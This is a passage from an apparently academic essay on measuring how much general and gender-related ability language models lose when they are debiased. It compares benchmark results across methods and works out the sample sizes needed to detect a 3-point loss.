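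BiasFreeBench, the 2025 comparison by Xu and colleagues, shows why a method's small loss should be judged alongside how much bias it removed. The table gives the changes for three training methods, in percentage points. "Bias-free answers" is the share of ambiguous BBQ questions that the model answered with "unknown" or against the stereotype. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions, and COPA consists of questions about which of two events is the more plausible cause or effect.

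| Model | Method | Bias-free answers | BoolQ | COPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Supervised fine-tuning | −0.30 | −0.03 | 0 |
| | Preference optimisation | +6.15 | +0.34 | −1 |
| | Task vector | +30.36 | −22.57 | −34 |
| Mistral 7B | Supervised fine-tuning | −0.07 | 0.00 | 0 |
| | Preference optimisation | +4.62 | −0.55 | 0 |
| | Task vector | +8.71 | −10.99 | −34 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Supervised fine-tuning | +0.12 | +0.03 | +1 |
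| | Preference optimisation | −0.87 | +0.30 | +1 |
| | Task vector | +20.28 | −14.53 | −13 |
| DeepSeek 7B | Supervised fine-tuning | −7.62 | −0.46 | −2 |
| | Preference optimisation | +6.83 | −0.61 | −2 |
| | Task vector | +39.94 | −11.65 | −15 |

Supervised fine-tuning barely reduced the models' abilities, but it also removed almost no bias on this test, so its good utility scores are weak evidence that debiasing does little harm. Preference optimisation is a better example of a method that does little harm. It improved bias scores by 5 to 7 points in three of the four models and changed ability by at most 2 points. Task vectors removed the most bias but seriously damaged ability. Llama's COPA score fell from 94% to 60%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Some of the apparent reduction in bias may come from that damage, because a confused answer can count as "unknown".

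Xu and colleagues ran these ability tests only on the methods that involve training. They found that prompts reduced bias more, but did not measure whether prompts also reduced the model's abilities.

Researchers can also describe a loss mildly even when their results plainly show it. In *Debiasing LLMs by Masking Unfairness-Driving Attention Heads*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) asked a model the same sensitive questions twice, once demanding an immediate answer and once asking it to think step by step. They used another model to judge each answer fair or unfair, then switched off the attention heads most strongly linked to the unfair answers. When the models had to answer immediately, the share of unfair answers fell from 57.9% to 28.5% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 31.7% to 10.8% in Qwen2.5 7B.

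On MMLU-CF, a version of MMLU designed to keep its questions out of training data, Llama's accuracy fell from 58.75% to 52.10% and Qwen's from 60.40% to 58.15%. Han and colleagues call these losses "modest" and say in their abstract that the method does not harm utility. But Llama lost 6.65 points on MMLU-CF and another 4.2 on GSM8K. Most of this damage must be general rather than limited to gender, because if 2% of the MMLU-CF questions depended on gender, getting all of them wrong would lower the score by at most 2 points.

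KnowBias amplifies selected neurons whenever a model runs, rather than switching components off. In *Knowing Bias, Doing Better*, Pan, Raj and colleagues (2026) use simple questions, such as whether race influences problem-solving skills (the expected answer is no), to find neurons that help a model recognise bias. As few as 45 questions were enough to find a useful set. They tested three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on COPA, OpenBookQA and ARC, which cover common sense and school science, and report that KnowBias largely preserved the models' abilities. Five of the seven rival methods often caused substantial losses on the same tests. The loss from debiasing evidently varies a great deal between methods, and some methods cause little loss on general tests.

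### What an unchanged score can mean

An unchanged benchmark score after debiasing could mean that the model lost nothing, that it got worse on related items too few to affect the score, or that it lost an ability the benchmark doesn't test.

The smaller a benchmark is, the less able it is to rule out a diluted loss. The table below assumes that 2% of the items in each benchmark depend on gender, that 14% of all answers change after debiasing, and that scores on the other items stay the same on average. It uses the earlier formula for the smallest difference that a paired test would detect 80% of the time. COPA's size is inferred from Xu and colleagues' results, which are all whole percentages.

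| Benchmark | Items | Gender-dependent items | Smallest detectable fall in the total | Fall on gender-dependent items needed to produce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 281 | 0.9 points | 44 points |
| MMLU-CF | 10,000 | 200 | 1.0 points | 52 points |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 26 | 2.9 points | impossible |
| IFEval | 541 | 11 | 4.5 points | impossible |
| COPA | 100 | 2 | 10.5 points | impossible |

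"Impossible" means that a model could get every gender-dependent item wrong and the fall in its total score would still be too small to detect. The 2% share of such items is only an illustration, and the true share is probably lower for arithmetic problems. Saito and colleagues' results suggest that the sensitivity figures are not too pessimistic, because one version of Dream lost 1.6 points on MMLU, or about 225 questions, and the loss was still not statistically significant.

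These benchmarks can therefore rule out a large general loss, which is their users' main concern, but on their own they could miss a loss of 10 or 20 points on questions about gender.

Losses on material outside the benchmark are harder to estimate because they can't be calculated from results on its items. *A Heuristic Perspective* acknowledges a possible source of such losses. Some associations are ordinary knowledge, such as Christians being more likely than others to be in churches, and the paper treats separating these from harmful stereotypes as an unsolved problem. HEIMAT's training objective simply makes predictions for different groups more alike. GLUE has few items that would show whether this also removed knowledge of true differences.

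The bias score in Han and colleagues' study may count a loss on a related topic as an improvement. One of their examples of an unfair answer states that research consistently finds women more likely to take on caregiving roles. The judge marked it as unfair because the model chose women instead of refusing to choose. A model that stopped reporting this finding would get a better fairness score, although the finding is a fact about society and not a judgement about women's abilities.

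The unmeasured loss can also be an increase in another bias. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) found that reducing one kind of bias often worsened other kinds, or the model's general language ability. The HEIMAT results are mixed on CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs in which a model should prefer the stereotyped sentence half the time, for a score of 50. After BERT was trained against only gender and race bias, its score for religion improved from 71.4 to 43.8, but its score for age worsened from 55.2 to 63.2. Meade and colleagues warn that such scores are unstable, partly because some categories are small. The religion category has only 105 examples.

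A researcher needs a test on a topic to conclude that a model lost nothing on it. In the best result of this kind so far, BERT kept 96% of its gender facts after Chen and colleagues applied their FAST method.

### Disambiguated BBQ questions as a utility test

Many debiasing studies use a bias benchmark that already includes a test of utility on related topics. In the disambiguated half of BBQ, for example, the text contains the answer, so a model that has become too cautious will wrongly reply "unknown".

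Measuring the loss requires the model's accuracy on BBQ's disambiguated questions. Pan and colleagues use both halves of BBQ to measure bias, but the bias score for the disambiguated half leaves out "unknown" answers. If a model answers "unknown" to 900 of 1,000 disambiguated questions and splits the other 100 evenly between following and opposing the stereotype, its bias score is a perfect 0, but its accuracy is at most 10%.

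Saito and colleagues report accuracy on disambiguated questions in an appendix, and the results are evidence against a loss concentrated on related topics. LLaDA originally answered 94.2% of these questions correctly. Supervised fine-tuning raised this to 96.5%, and to about 99% with the strongest penalties. Plain self-distillation lowered it to 93.4%, a small but significant drop of about 40 questions in 5,000. The same version of the model lost 3.6 points on GSM8K, so debiasing hurt its arithmetic more than its answers to questions about social groups.

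There are two reasons for caution. First, the training data also came from BBQ and included disambiguated questions, so the models practised this skill in the same format. Second, the passage always supplies the answer, so these questions test whether a model will use evidence about a person. A model could score 99% without knowing facts about gender, such as how X-linked disorders are inherited.

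Researchers can also use the same questions to help distinguish a lost shortcut from a lost ability if they split accuracy by whether the evidence agrees with the stereotype.

### A design that could detect a 3-point loss

A better study would compare items whose answers depend on gender with control items whose answers do not. The controls should resemble the gender-dependent items in format, length, subject and difficulty. For a question about an X-linked disorder, the control could be a question about a recessive disorder carried on another chromosome, which males and females inherit in the same way. For "The king laughed because ___" (answer: "he"), the control could be "The kings laughed because ___" (answer: "they"). Both sentences test whether the pronoun agrees with the noun, but only the first requires the model to know the noun's gender.

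The original and debiased models then answer every item under the same conditions. To detect a loss of 3 points on the related items alone, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of success, the study needs

$$n = \frac{(1.960 + 0.842)^2\, p_{\text{disc}}}{0.03^2} \approx 8{,}724\, p_{\text{disc}}$$

items, where $p_{\text{disc}}$ is again the share of items that exactly one of the two models gets right. Showing that the loss is concentrated takes more, because the study must detect that the related items fell by 3 points more than the controls did. The errors in the two changes add up, so each group needs

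$$n = \frac{(1.960 + 0.842)^2\, (p_R + p_C)}{0.03^2}$$

items, where $p_R$ and $p_C$ are the shares for the related and control items. If the two shares are equal, the numbers are:

| Share of items that exactly one model gets right | Items to detect a 3-point loss | Items in each group to detect a 3-point difference from the controls |
|---|---|---|
| 4.8% | 419 | 838 |
| 10% | 873 | 1,745 |
| 14% | 1,222 | 2,443 |
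| 20% | 1,745 | 3,490 |

Here is an invented result with 1,750 items in each group and a share of 10%:

| | Related items | Control items |
|---|---|---|
| Right before debiasing, wrong after | 114 | 90 |
| Wrong before debiasing, right after | 61 | 85 |
| Net loss | 53 (3.0 points) | 5 (0.3 points) |

The related items lost 2.7 points more than the controls. The standard error of that difference is $\sqrt{175 + 175}/1750$, or 1.1 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.6 to 4.8. The loss is therefore concentrated on the related items, although its exact size is uncertain. If half of the related items favour the stereotype and half oppose it, each half has 875 items, which is just enough to detect a 3-point change in that half alone.

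A researcher who expects no loss can use the same items to support that claim. With a share of 10%, a one-sided test on about 690 related items has an 80% chance of ruling out a loss of 3 points or more if the true change is zero.

These numbers apply when the items are independent. Many tests consist of a few templates filled in with different words, so one change in the model can alter a whole group of answers at once. If the items come in groups of four and the changes within a group have a correlation of 0.5, the study needs 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 times as many items.

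Adding test items doesn't correct for chance differences between training runs, so a study of a training method should repeat the debiasing several times. It should also test a model given the same amount of extra training without debiasing, because extra training alone can change scores. Finally, it should report how much bias was reduced in each version, because a method may show little loss only because it removed little bias.

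Some existing tests are nearly large enough. DiFair's 984 gender-specific sentences could detect a 3-point loss at a share of 10% if the researcher scored whether the model chose the correct gender instead of how strongly it preferred one. BBQ has roughly 2,800 disambiguated questions about gender identity, but they come from far fewer templates. Neither test includes matched controls, so a researcher would have to write them.
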